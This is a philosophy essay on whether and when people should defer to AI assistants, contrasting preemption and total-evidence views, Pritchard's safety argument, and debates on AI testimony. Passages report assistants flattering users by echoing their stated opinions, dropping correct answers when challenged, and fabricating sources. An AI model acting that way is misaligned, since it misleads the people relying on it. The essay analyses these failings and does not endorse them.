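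According to Keren, Al lacks a justified belief that Sue has good reasons for her view. Authority over belief differs in this respect from authority over action. A government can create a reason to drive on the left by ordering everyone to do so, but an expert can't create a reason to believe something by asserting it. She can only pass on the support that her own reasons provide, so if she has none, her word is misleading. This complicates the case for deferring to an assistant, because it is unclear whether an assistant has reasons for anything.

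### Whether an AI system can be an authority

On the usual view, an epistemic authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does. Knowing something involves believing it, and most philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs. Yet people use these models much as novices use experts. According to Mizrahi (2025) in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, the philosopher Rico Hauswald saw three ways to resolve this. We could deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the account of authority so that it doesn't require beliefs. He chose the third. For him, deferring to an AI system means treating its outputs as signs of what is true, strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. They are good signs if they are reliably connected to the facts.

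In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) adopts Christoph Jäger's definition of authority, on which an authority must be much better placed than the user on the subject, and the user must correctly believe that it is able and ready to help her. Lange calls AI systems that meet this standard artificial epistemic authorities. He thinks it very plausible that some already exist, and he counts this as a reason to reject accounts on which an authority must have beliefs. According to a review of her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski herself allows an authority to be an object or even a strategy.

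Critics think Hauswald's definition makes epistemic authority too easy to attain. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that it would make tree rings epistemic authorities, because they reliably indicate a tree's age. Mizrahi argues that language models are "bullshit machines", meaning systems that produce output without regard for truth, and that they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini, denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar criticism by arguing that an AI system could be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert.

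Much of this dispute is about who deserves a title. The 90 and 70 in the example could also describe the reliability of a thermometer and of a hand on a child's forehead, and a parent should still go by the thermometer. Hauswald is right that the track-record argument depends on whether a source is reliable, not on whether it has beliefs.

But the tree-ring example does show that reliability isn't enough for preemption. A source can replace a person's reasons, and not merely outweigh them, only if its answer already reflects them. A forester who guesses that a tree is 150 years old and then counts 200 rings should drop his guess. If he also knows that droughts sometimes cause a tree to form two rings in a year, he should keep using that knowledge, because the ring count isn't adjusted for it. If a colleague who knew about the droughts still said 200, her judgment could replace his reasoning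 about them.

### Reasons the authority has already considered

*Preemptive Authority* builds its defence of preemption on this idea, which Grundmann developed with Jan Constantin. In Grundmann's example, a pupil named Sara learns from her teacher that Einstein discovered that two events need not be either simultaneous or not. This seems absurd given her everyday experience. But Einstein had the same experience and was much better at working out what follows from it. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from the best available assessment of it, so her conclusion will most likely be irrational.

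Grundmann explains preemption as a case of undercutting defeat, in which a person learns that some of her evidence doesn't properly support her belief. For example, someone sees widgets that look red, then hears from a trustworthy colleague that they are under a red light. The widgets still look red, but their appearance no longer helps show what colour they are. Similarly, Sara still has her everyday experience, but she can't rationally use it to decide whether Einstein is right.

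This holds only if Sara has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence Einstein lacked, that he is relying on something outside his field, or that the evidence allows more than one equally rational answer. For example, if she had seen something through a telescope the night before that nobody else had seen, her teacher's word would not preempt that observation.

If the assistant in the 90/70 example has already taken account of everything the user knows, her answers are just a less accurate version of its own. She would have to agree with it on 75 questions out of 100 to be right 70 per cent of the time, and it would be right 90 per cent of the time whether she agreed or not. Her disagreement would therefore give her no reason to lower her confidence in its answer to 79 per cent. Preemption is correct when the assistant's answer already reflects her reasons, but she should let any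 independent reasons affect her confidence.

An assistant probably has most of what a user knows about a medicine in general, either in its training data or through search, but not what her pharmacist told her yesterday or the batch number on her box. She can type these in, which Sara could not do with Einstein, and Lange recommends asking the system for a fresh assessment in such cases. But assistants tend to agree with their users. If she writes that she is sure all the batches are affected and the assistant changes its answer, it may only be repeating her opinion. She would learn more by giving it the batch number and the pharmacist's remark without saying what she believes.

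### Three objections that AI may make worse

Lange rejects preemption because he thinks three familiar objections to it become stronger when the authority is a machine. But he also thinks it is even more tempting with AI than with people, because some systems outperform experts in narrow tasks, don't get tired and improve quickly. He adds that they may have fewer conflicts of interest because they are free from social and economic pressure. That may be true of a program that reads X-rays, but the companies that build general assistants have commercial interests, which Hume would have told us to take into account.

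One objection is that authorities sometimes overlook things that a layperson knows. A patient can often see that a doctor hasn't understood or is in a hurry. Lange fears that users of a system with an impressive record will assume it has already considered whatever they know, and so will defer even when it hasn't. The arithmetic gives some support to this worry, since preemption is justified when the system has considered the user's reasons, and she usually can't check directly whether it has. But this is a danger of misapplying preemption, and Grundmann's conditions already forbid her to assume that the system has considered her reasons when she has grounds to think it hasn't.

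Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption can trap people in corrupt communities. Someone raised to defer to a bad authority, and to ignore her own reasons when they conflict with it, is unlikely to discover that it is bad. Lange thinks AI could make this worse, because systems that select what people see can shape their beliefs without their noticing. These systems also don't hesitate or show doubt as a human authority might. His description fits a recommendation feed better than an assistant that users question directly. Assistants do contradict themselves and sometimes express doubt, although their tone is a poor guide to how much they know.

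The third objection is that a person who defers to an authority sets aside her own reasons for a belief. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that if those reasons are good and she doesn't base the belief on them, she loses a kind of justification. A juror who has seen conclusive evidence of guilt isn't justified in believing the defendant guilty if he votes to convict because he dislikes the man's face. Dormandy would let a person base a belief on her own reasons as well as on the authority's word. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, thinks the problem is especially serious when the person and the authority already agree. A botanist who has correctly identified a mushroom would have to stop relying on what she saw as soon as a better botanist confirmed it.

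Lange argues that the loss is greater with AI because many systems give a verdict without any reasons. A doctor who abandons her own reading of a scan for an opaque program's verdict gives up an understanding of the case and gets none in return. An assistant usually offers reasons, though they may not be what produced its answer. If it explains that a faulty machine led to the recall of batches made in a certain month, the woman can check the date on her box. The explanation helps her only if it is true, but she is better off than the doctor.

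Grundmann replies to the point about agreement that it is still safer to rely on the expert, since a layperson may have reached the right answer by luck. That is a reason to choose the expert's judgment over the layperson's own reasoning if the belief can rest on only one of them, but it doesn't show why the belief can't rest on both. If the two botanists examined different features of the mushroom, their agreement makes a mistake less likely, just as agreement raised the user's confidence to 95 per cent in the example.

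### Lange's total evidence view

Lange therefore defends a total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict should be weighed together with one's own reasons. A reliable system's output counts heavily, but the user's reasons still count too. He turns this into a rule for deciding when to defer. By default, the user defers to a system that has shown itself to be an authority, but she withholds or reconsiders her deference in any of four situations:

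- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated. A program tested on chest X-rays has no authority over ankles.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a habit of confusing two drugs with similar names.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a letter about the recall that arrived that morning.

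Lange claims several advantages for this approach. People stay involved because they have to look out for such situations, which he hopes will protect their skills. The approach also gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on ethics, since somebody has to notice when one of the conditions applies. And it explains why distrusting an AI system can be rational if the system has no good track record.

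He also thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to detect when something has gone wrong. Medical imaging systems tested in rigorous clinical trials come close. A general assistant answers questions about drug recalls, medieval history and boiler repairs, and nobody has validated it for everything people ask. Under a strict reading of the rule, then, the woman with the tablets is not permitted to defer at all.

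Lange's standard seems too strict for everyday questions. If a user has checked 50 of the assistant's answers about her medicines against the leaflets and found 48 correct, she has a record of its accuracy on that subject, even without a clinical trial. She can reasonably give such answers a lot of weight without calling the assistant an authority. Lange's standard is more convincing where the stakes are high, as in diagnosis. The reliability of her own judgement also matters. If she is right 70 per cent of the time and refuses to defer to an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time, she will be wrong three times as often.

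### Whether the two views differ in practice

Preemptionists already accept most of Lange's exceptions. Grundmann holds that expertise is relative to a domain, so an expert's opinion on a question outside her domain doesn't preempt a layperson's own reasons. Evidence of bias or repeated error can defeat the belief that someone is an expert. Disagreement among experts is what Grundmann calls social evidence, which a layperson may use even when her own reasons about the subject are preempted. Evidence that the expert hasn't considered is not preempted either. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a restricted version of preemptionism that also allows rational disagreement with authorities in a limited range of cases.

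Lange's rule is closer to preemption than his definition suggests. Unless one of the four exceptions applies, the user must defer, and she cannot act on reasons of her own that the system has probably considered. In the great majority of cases, a careful follower of Lange will believe the same thing as a careful follower of Grundmann.

Lackey objects that a preemptionist can't reject an authority's claim for being obviously false, because she has set aside the reasons that make it look false. Zagzebski discusses a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life, and says that such advice could lead the patient to stop regarding him as an authority. Grundmann thinks the patient may reject the advice because she would surely have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them, but not because it strikes her as absurd. He thinks she can also use logic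 or knowledge from another field, which is how we can dismiss a weather forecaster who predicts a rain of potatoes.

Grundmann has good reason to distrust the feeling that an answer is absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers the contestant a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but Grundmann cites studies in which about 85 per cent of people decline. A user who rejected an assistant's correct answer to this puzzle because it felt obviously wrong would be making a common mistake. But if an assistant tells her to take 4,000 pills, she doesn't need a theory to justify calling a doctor first, and Grundmann suggests that high stakes may require a second opinion.

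The two views differ more over how a user can tell that a source has become unreliable. In the 90/70 example, the user and the assistant disagree on about 34 questions in 100. If an update cut the assistant's accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent, they would disagree on about 46. She could notice that change over a few months without looking anything up, but only if she kept forming her own opinions and giving them some weight. Each opinion is too weak to overturn an answer, but more frequent disagreement can show that the answers have got worse.

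A strict preemptionist seems unable to count a user's disagreements with the assistant as evidence that it has become less accurate. Grundmann says that no number of vivid red impressions can defeat the information that the widgets are under a red light. But the light would produce those impressions anyway, so they are no evidence that it is off, whereas the user would disagree with the assistant less often if it were still accurate. A less strict preemptionist could let her use her disagreements to judge the assistant, but not to judge any particular answer. This sounds sensible, and it concedes to Lange that users should keep thinking about the questions they ask.

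A user needs evidence to identify a good source. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. The tension eases if the evidence about the source is different from the evidence about the question. For example, a user can judge an assistant by its past answers about other medicines and still take its word about the one she is asking about now.

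### When the user's own evidence is bad

So far the user's 70 per cent reliability has come from ordinary, fallible evidence. Now suppose that someone has been forging recall notices, and that in a week she has seen 30 posts claiming that every batch of her tablets is dangerous. Her reliability on such questions has dropped to 55 per cent, but she doesn't notice the drop, because a claim she has seen 30 times seems familiar and well supported. If the assistant is still right 90 per cent of the time, preemption helps most in this case. Under preemption she ignores the posts, whereas under the total evidence view she has to give them the weight they deserve, which she is in no position to judge.

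An example from Grundmann shows how easily she could go wrong. He imagines an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time at mental arithmetic, and 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. If all 1,000 get the same answer to a sum, their agreement outweighs the expert's answer, but only if they worked it out independently. If each layperson is right 51 per cent of the time but 999 of them copied from one, the crowd supports its answer by odds of only 51 to 49, against the expert's 9 to 1. Likewise, thirty posts that copy a single forgery provide no more evidence than the forgery itself, which may be worse than no evidence.

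A follower of the total evidence view can accept all this and reply that she should give copied posts almost no weight. That is correct, but she has to know that they are copies. Preemption is less demanding here, which is an advantage for someone who is tired, busy or new to the subject.

This advantage is limited because forgers can also attack her reasons for trusting the assistant. A post may claim that the assistant's developer takes money from the drug manufacturer. An impressive-sounding institute that employs no scientists may contradict the assistant's answer. Somebody may circulate a "leaked memo" that the assistant has supposedly never seen. If she believes these things, she has three of Lange's four reasons for withholding deference: evidence of bias, a disagreeing authority and new information. Preemptionists accept the same reasons as defeaters, so their view is equally vulnerable.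 She has to ask how likely she would be to see each claim if it were false, and in her feed that may be very likely.

The assistant may also have found the same forged posts. When her errors and the assistant's were independent, their agreement raised the chance that they were right to 95 per cent. If both relied on one forged notice, their agreement adds nothing, and she is most likely to be misled when the assistant seems to confirm what she thought. Neither view protects her here unless she checks the source of the assistant's answer.

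Grundmann admits that his view has an uncomfortable result for people cut off from other sources. If the patient with the 4,000 pills lives in an isolated community and has never heard another medical opinion, it may be rational for her to believe her doctor. Lange wants users to remain able to notice when they are in a corrupt environment. But the total evidence view, which has the patient weigh everything she has heard, will not help her much if all of it comes from the same community.

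Some of her evidence, however, doesn't come from the community. Grundmann agrees that a patient whose doctor says she is not in pain may go by what she feels, because the doctor has no comparable access to it. The woman with the tablets has similar evidence. Suppose the assistant says that the recalled tablets are white, but she can see that hers are yellow. Both views let her rely on the colour, since the assistant has never seen her tablets and no forger could have changed them. The colour is a better reason to question the assistant's answer than all 30 posts together, even though the posts feel like much more evidence.

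## The case that trusting an assistant does not give knowledge

The woman can see the colour of her tablets, so she doesn't need to rely on the assistant for that. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that without such support of her own, she cannot know what an assistant tells her, even if it is true. He accepts that generative AI, including assistants, is generally reliable. But he argues that a belief based only on its output could too easily have been false, so better scores on accuracy tests would not be enough to answer him.

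### From trust to safety

Pritchard, like Baier, thinks that trusting a person takes more than relying on an object. A person who gives us information must also tell us what she believes to be true. A liar who has his facts wrong, and so tells the truth by accident, has still betrayed his listener. Pritchard argues that generative AI cannot meet this condition because it imitates human reasoning without understanding the language it uses, and so has no beliefs to present. He compares it in this respect to a thermometer. People who trust it as they would trust a friend are misled by the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with thought because it talks like a person.

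He acknowledges that some researchers disagree about understanding. Either way, the woman might still rely on the assistant as she would on a thermometer. Pritchard's more important argument is that generative AI isn't trustworthy even as an object:

1. Relying on a source is appropriate only if the source could not easily be wrong.
2. A person knows something only if, forming her belief the way she did, she could not easily have ended up with a false one.
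3. Generative AI could easily be wrong, even though it is usually right.
4. So relying on its word alone is inappropriate, and a belief based only on its word is not knowledge.

Philosophers call the property in the second premise "safety". Pritchard shows how it differs from reliability by imagining a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but, because of a design flaw, very nearly fails on every jump. He counts it as statistically reliable but not safe, and says nobody should trust it.

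Pritchard gives the example of a man who concludes from the odds alone that his lottery ticket has lost. The man is almost certainly right, but Pritchard says he doesn't know it, because he would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. If he reads the result in a respected newspaper, he does know, because such papers go to great lengths to print the right numbers.

Probability can't explain this difference. Suppose a ticket wins once in 10 million draws and the newspaper misprints the winning numbers once in 100,000. A reader's belief about which numbers came up is then 100 times more likely to be false than the man's belief that his ticket lost. Most people would still say the reader knows the numbers and the man doesn't know he has lost. The newspaper can be wrong only if someone makes a mistake and someone else misses it, whereas a ticket can win without anything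 unusual happening.

### Whether indifference to truth makes a source unsafe

Pritchard's evidence for the third premise is that generative AI fabricates, sometimes inventing the sources it cites. Human experts also say false things, but only because they are confused or lying. Pritchard thinks neither explains AI fabrication, since a system usually withdraws a false answer as soon as the user objects, whereas a confused expert would need persuading and a liar would probably stick to his story. He concludes that the system is indifferent to truth. It gives accurate answers by default because it has learned to imitate people who give them, but its answers don't have to be accurate, so it also gives false ones easily and in surprising places.

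Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* takes its title from a 2024 article in which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make a similar charge. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a liar cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care. They call it soft if the speaker merely lacks concern for truth, and hard if he also means to mislead people about what he is up to. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, and suggest more tentatively that it may produce the hard kind, since its designers built it to seem concerned with truth. In Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a critic who has published a reply says the charge misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was a moral one.

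Frankfurt said that bullshit need not be false, so calling an assistant's answers bullshit doesn't settle how easily it goes wrong or how far anyone can rely on it. "Indifferent to truth" can mean that a source has no concern for truth, or that its answers don't depend on what is true. A thermometer has no concern for truth, but its reading depends on the temperature. A man who makes up football scores to impress his friends is indifferent in both ways. If an assistant is right about recalls 98 times in 100, its answers must depend on the facts, through its training text or the pages it finds.

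The quick retractions are weak evidence too. Assistants tend to agree with their users, so they may also withdraw a correct answer when someone objects, just as a timid pupil may give way to a confident teacher after working out the answer carefully. The habit is still a worry, because if the woman would have got a false answer by sounding doubtful, the true one she did get was somewhat fragile.

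Pritchard also mentions pairs of images that look identical to people, where a system describes one correctly and gets the other completely wrong. This is closer to the evidence his argument needs, because a tiny change turns a right answer into a wrong one. However, the study he cites dates from 2019, and researchers searched for changes that would fool the system. A failure that happens only when somebody engineers it may not be one that could easily happen to an ordinary user.

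The way language models write provides a better argument for his premise. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Suppose that after "the recall covers", the model puts 97 per cent on "certain" and 3 per cent on "all". The woman's true belief then depends on a random draw, much like the lottery, and if she had asked again she might have got the false answer without any malfunction. But this argument works only where a false answer has an appreciable probability. If the model puts all but a billionth of the probability on Paris as the capital of France, a wrong answer could happen no more easily than a misprint in a careful newspaper.

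### Safety from one question to the next

Suppose two parachute clubs each have 100 members, and each member has his own parachute. In one club, every parachute comes close to failing on every jump, and one jump in 100 ends in failure. In the other, 99 parachutes are sound and one has a cut cord. Both clubs have the same record, but 99 members of the second are safe. Similarly, an assistant that is right 98 per cent of the time might be at risk of error on every question or only on some. There is some reason to expect the second pattern, since Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to gaps in the training data, which are much more likely for an obscure poet's birthday than for the capital of France.

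Pritchard could reply that a user can't tell which kind of question she is asking. That is a serious practical problem, but his definition of safety doesn't require that she can. A reader can learn the lottery results from a newspaper without knowing how the paper checks them.

The dispute depends partly on how we describe the way she formed her belief. If we say that she believed what an assistant told her, the description also covers invented birthdays, and her belief looks unsafe. If we say that she believed an assistant that had found and summarised the regulator's notice, her belief looks much safer. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. Pritchard chooses a narrow description in the lottery example, considering lottery results in a respected newspaper rather than everything in print, and he would need a reason not to be equally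 specific about assistants.

One way to find out how fragile an answer is would be to ask again under slightly different conditions. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, turn this idea into a test, drawing on philosophers' work on safety. They ask a model to choose between two options and then see whether its choice survives four kinds of variation:

- repeating the original question
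- changing the wording or the order of the options without changing the decision
- adding details that make the situation more specific
- moving to a broader or related situation

A recommendation that fails either of the first two tests gets no warrant, so the user has no basis for relying on it. One that fails only when details are added gets conditional warrant, and those that get further through the tests receive basic or strong warrant. On 100 questions covering 22 topics, recommendations with stronger warrant tended to be ones on which people independently agreed. The association was positive for all seven models and statistically significant for six.

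Vardi and Sedoc designed the test for decisions that have no checkable right answer, so it measures whether answers are stable, not whether they are true. A model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it however the user words the question. If the woman asks about the recall in two fresh conversations and gets different answers, she learns that neither is safe to rely on, but she learns much less if the answers match.

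Retrieval should make many answers safer, but how safe they are depends on what else is online. In a common philosophical example, a man drives through a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. He correctly believes that it is a barn, and his eyesight is fine, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he could so easily have looked at a fake. An assistant that finds the one genuine recall notice among 20 forgeries may leave a user in the same position. Her belief is true and the summary is faithful, but her belief is unsafe because the assistant could easily have relied on a forgery.

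### Newspapers, encyclopedias and clocks

A standard that rules out assistants may also rule out many other sources. A respected newspaper's lottery results are safe, but its first reports from a battlefield could easily be wrong. An online encyclopedia that anyone can edit may be accurate at noon and vandalised five minutes later. On a strict reading of Pritchard's standard, someone who looks up a date there at noon doesn't know it, which most people would find too severe. If we relax the standard by looking only at the kind of entry she read and how quickly editors repair it, we should also judge assistants by the kind of question they are asked.

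Assistants may still do worse by that measure. Somebody checks the lottery numbers before a newspaper prints them, but nobody at the company that built the assistant reads its answer about the recall before the woman does. Testing the assistant beforehand can show how often such answers are right, but it can't catch an error in this particular answer.

A user can also make her belief safer by believing something less precise. Iizuka (*Taking It Not at Face Value*, 2024) considers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller's objection that no clock is perfectly accurate, so nobody could be justified in believing the time it shows. Iizuka replies that a person who sees a clock at 1:55:06 believes only that it is about 1:55. Similarly, if an assistant answers that a poet was born on 14 March 1871, a user might conclude only that he was born in the later nineteenth century. Many of the wrong dates the assistant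 could have given would have led her to the same true belief.

### Whether the speaker has to believe it

Jennifer Lackey imagined a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well because it is her job. The teacher doesn't know that evolution happened, because she doesn't believe it, but her pupils come to know it from her lessons. Lackey used the example to show that a speaker can pass on knowledge she lacks. Iizuka notes that Lackey requires what the speaker says to be reliable, but doesn't require the speaker to know it.

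Pritchard uses the same teacher to support his condition on trusting people. He thinks a pupil who gave up his family's creationism because of her lessons would feel betrayed on learning that she never believed them. That may be so, although some pupils would surely just be amused. But Pritchard also says her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. If so, an assistant's lack of beliefs doesn't prevent it from giving people knowledge, and his conclusion about knowledge depends entirely on safety.

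The teacher's lessons are safe because she follows a curriculum that experts have checked, and a colleague would soon notice if she departed from it. An assistant that summarises the regulator's notice is in a similar position as long as it keeps to the notice. Lackey herself would not call its output testimony, since she thinks only persons can testify. In an abstract published by UC Irvine (2026), Ted Mark suggests treating a language model's output as an indirect report of what some authoritative speaker would say. A court interpreter gives reports of this kind, and it does not matter whether he believes the witness.

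*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) makes a different objection, that language models are sometimes right by luck. It applies Ernest Sosa's distinction between succeeding through competence and merely succeeding to cases where a model takes the correct action but explains it incorrectly. A bad explanation doesn't prove that the model was lucky, since a baker may always know when the bread is done and still be wrong about how she can tell. But because a model's explanation can be wrong when its answer is right, users shouldn't treat a plausible explanation as a check on the answer.

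### Accountability and "AI-testimony"

Even if belief doesn't matter, somebody might have to answer for what a source says. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that asserting something is an action, and that machines can't be responsible for their actions, so nobody can hold them to account for the value of what they output. Koskinen, in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a similar worry about research. Many philosophers think that scientists who can't check one another's work must trust colleagues who can take responsibility for it. On this view, a biologist may use a microscope she doesn't understand because she can trust an engineer who does. Koskinen argues that many AI systems don't allow this kind of trust, because they are too complex for anyone, including their developers, to understand fully, so nobody can take full, informed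 responsibility for them.

Koskinen discusses an answer from Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who hold that scientists may rely on an opaque computation if thorough testing shows that it consistently gives reliable results. She thinks this describes what scientists do but replaces trust with reliance and leaves out responsibility. Medicine suggests that reliance and responsibility can go together, because a company can answer for a product's record without understanding how the product works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane discovered its mechanism in 1971, and its manufacturers were responsible for it throughout. Koskinen could fairly reply that aspirin doesn't make judgments, whereas an AI system may have settled questions of value in ways that nobody chose.

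For the woman with the tablets, accountability matters mainly because it affects accuracy. A newspaper that prints a correction tells all its readers about the mistake. If an assistant gives her a wrong answer in a private conversation, there may be nobody else who has seen it and can correct it.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, agrees that machines have no intentions and can't bear responsibility, but proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, for learning from them. A person gets knowledge by AI-testimony if three conditions hold: the system's output states something true or lets her infer it; an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved; and receiving it feels to her much like being told by a person. Neither a recorded station announcement nor a phone reading out her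 brother's text message qualifies. Freiman assigns responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system but leaves open how they should share it.

Freiman's category helps describe what assistants do without pretending that they are people. It doesn't answer Pritchard, because the definition requires the output to be true but doesn't require it to be reliable or safe. Read literally, the definition implies that a student gains knowledge when an assistant invents a birthday that happens to be correct. One of Freiman's examples is a virtual assistant that reports the number of Covid-19 vaccine doses given worldwide, using the World Health Organization's figures. He expects the output of language models to count as well. The category would then include both a figure copied from a database and a figure that a model produced from memory, although the second is much easier to get wrong.

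Other philosophers doubt that a new category is needed. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI can testify but finds Freiman's notion of "quasi-testimony" unnecessary. Bell objects that new definitions do little to settle when reliance is justified, and would rather reason about an assistant as if it were a human witness, while keeping track of the differences. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, takes a similar approach and reaches a harsher conclusion than Pritchard: on the main theories of testimony, beliefs based only on a language model's output are not even justified. He allows, however, that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances. His conclusion may not apply to a user who has checked the model's earlier answers on the same subject, because she is not relying on its output alone.

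### Acting on less than knowledge

Pritchard's first premise is harder to accept than his second. In one of his own examples of trusting an object, a golfer trusts a weather app about tomorrow's conditions. A forecast could easily be wrong, but it is still sensible for the golfer to plan around it. The premise seems obvious for parachutes because a failure is fatal, but a 1 per cent chance of death is enough reason to refuse a parachute, without any appeal to safety. Suppose one parachute always nearly fails but fails only once in 100,000 jumps, while another is sturdy but fails once in 100. Anyone who believed these figures should choose the first.

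Fragility still gives us a reason to doubt that the figures will hold under other conditions. A parachute that nearly fails in dry air may fail every time in damp air. Similarly, an assistant whose answers vary with small changes in wording may do well on a test and badly with users who phrase their questions differently.

John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley have argued that a person should treat something as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Even under this strict rule, the woman has reason to look at the box and call the pharmacist. She may not know that her batch is affected, but she can know that an assistant with a good record gave that answer. That would not be reason enough to stop taking her tablets without asking anyone, since stopping could be dangerous if the answer was wrong.

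Pritchard says that people can still gain knowledge by using an assistant if they have independent support, and that they should watch for fabrications and be ready to check. A good track record is support of a kind, because it gives the woman a reason to believe the next answer, but it doesn't make that answer any harder to get wrong, whereas opening the regulator's page does. Pritchard notes that parachutists carry a reserve so that a single failure can't easily kill them. A second assistant offers little protection of this kind if it has found the same forged notice.

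Iizuka calculates how much a user's own judgment could add. Suppose an assistant is right 60 per cent of the time, and the user correctly judges 90 per cent of its true answers and 90 per cent of its false ones. Out of 100 answers, she accepts 54 true ones and 4 false ones, so about 93 per cent of the beliefs she forms are true. If she does no better than chance, the figure falls to 60 per cent. Iizuka doesn't claim that people are as good at this as the example assumes, and points out that the signs they use to spot human falsehoods may be missing from an assistant's answers.

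Someone who follows Pritchard will mostly behave like someone who follows the total evidence view and weighs an assistant's answer as strong evidence. The two differ when an answer is very probably true but the user has no other support for it. On the total evidence view, a person who asks for the capital of Mongolia to finish a crossword can write in the answer because it is overwhelmingly likely to be true. Pritchard would have to say that it is inappropriate for her to rely on it, which is hard to believe. He could drop that claim and still deny that she knows the answer.

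His caution is more useful when people pass answers on or build on them. If the woman tells her neighbour that the recall covers only certain batches, he may assume she has checked, but if she says an assistant told her, he can decide whether to check himself. If a student bases an essay on 20 answers, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 67 per cent. If he thinks he knows each one, he has no reason to look for a mistake.

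## The case for keeping the ability to judge for oneself

Finding a mistake in an assistant's answer takes skill, and someone who always asks the assistant may lose that skill without practice. Experiments can test whether people do lose it, but why the loss would matter is a separate question. If the assistant is right far more often than its user, she might reasonably let the skill go, as many adults have done with long division.

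The case for keeping a skill also depends on which skill it is, because a good reason for keeping one may not apply to another. The woman with the tablets may remember facts about her medicines, such as what each one is for. She may be able to find the regulator's recall page without help, and to judge sources well enough to tell a genuine notice from a forged one. She may also be good at judging when to defer, asking the assistant about recalls but asking the pharmacist whether a new medicine is safe with her tablets.

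### Deference that undermines itself

Preemptionists and their critics agree that a person needs a reason to defer. For Zagzebski, it is her own conscientious judgment that she will do better by believing the authority. Someone who worries about heavy reliance on assistants can build an argument on this:

1. Deferring to a source is rational only if one has good reason to think it reliable on the subject.
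2. Sources change, so keeping such a reason over the years means choosing sources well and noticing when one fails.
3. Both of these take skill.
4. So if habitual deference destroys the skill, it eventually destroys the reason for deferring.

This argument is about habits, so the woman's belief about today's recall may still be fully justified. The problem would come years later, if she still trusted the assistant but could no longer tell whether it deserved her trust.

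The 90/70 example shows how that could happen. Suppose all the questions are about whether a recall notice is genuine, so that her 70 per cent measures her skill at judging sources. She could then notice the assistant's accuracy falling from 90 to 60 per cent, because their disagreements would rise from 34 in 100 to 46. If her own accuracy had already slipped to 60 per cent, disagreements would rise only from 42 to 48, and she would need roughly four times as many questions to be equally sure of the change. At 50 per cent she would be guessing, and would disagree with the assistant half the time however accurate it was, so she could not detect a decline by counting disagreements.

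Meanwhile, the track-record argument for deferring would have become stronger, because the gap between her accuracy and the assistant's would have grown. She would gain more by following a good assistant, but would be less able to tell whether hers was good.

The skills she can't do without are judging sources and judging when to defer. The argument gives her no reason to memorise facts or to practise searching. If she forgets what a medicine is for, or lets the assistant find the regulator's page, she can still open the link and judge what she sees. She does need a few facts, because she can't spot an implausible answer if she knows nothing about the subject.

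She might hand over even those. An independent laboratory could test assistants every month and publish the results, and she could use whichever one scored best. Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, thinks people are always in roughly this position with experts. He argues that a layperson can't identify genuine authorities on her own, just as she can't answer the scientific questions herself, so she has to rely on institutions to identify them. He accepts that when the institutions become corrupt, as Soviet science did when it promoted Trofim Lysenko's false theories for political reasons, people will defer to unreliable authorities without knowing it.

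A testing laboratory would greatly reduce the skill she needs. She would still have to choose a laboratory that the assistant's developer didn't own and check whether it had tested questions like hers. Both tasks require her to judge a source, but only once a year instead of every day.

### Skill as insurance

A person may also want to keep a skill in case the assistant becomes unavailable or unreliable. Its developer might withdraw it or change it in an update. Someone with a stake in the answers might also gain control over them. For instance, a drug manufacturer might pay to have recalls played down.

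Whether it is worth staying in practice at judging facts depends on how many errors it would prevent and how much they would matter. Suppose someone asks an assistant 200 factual questions a year, and each year there is a 1 in 20 chance that they will have to spend the whole year without one. Alone, they would get 70 per cent of the answers right if they had stayed in practice and 55 per cent if they hadn't. Staying in practice then prevents an average of 1.5 wrong answers a year (0.05 × 200 × 0.15). If it means working out 40 answers a year before asking the assistant, at five minutes each, it takes more than three hours. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend avoiding errors about medicines, but too much for errors about football.

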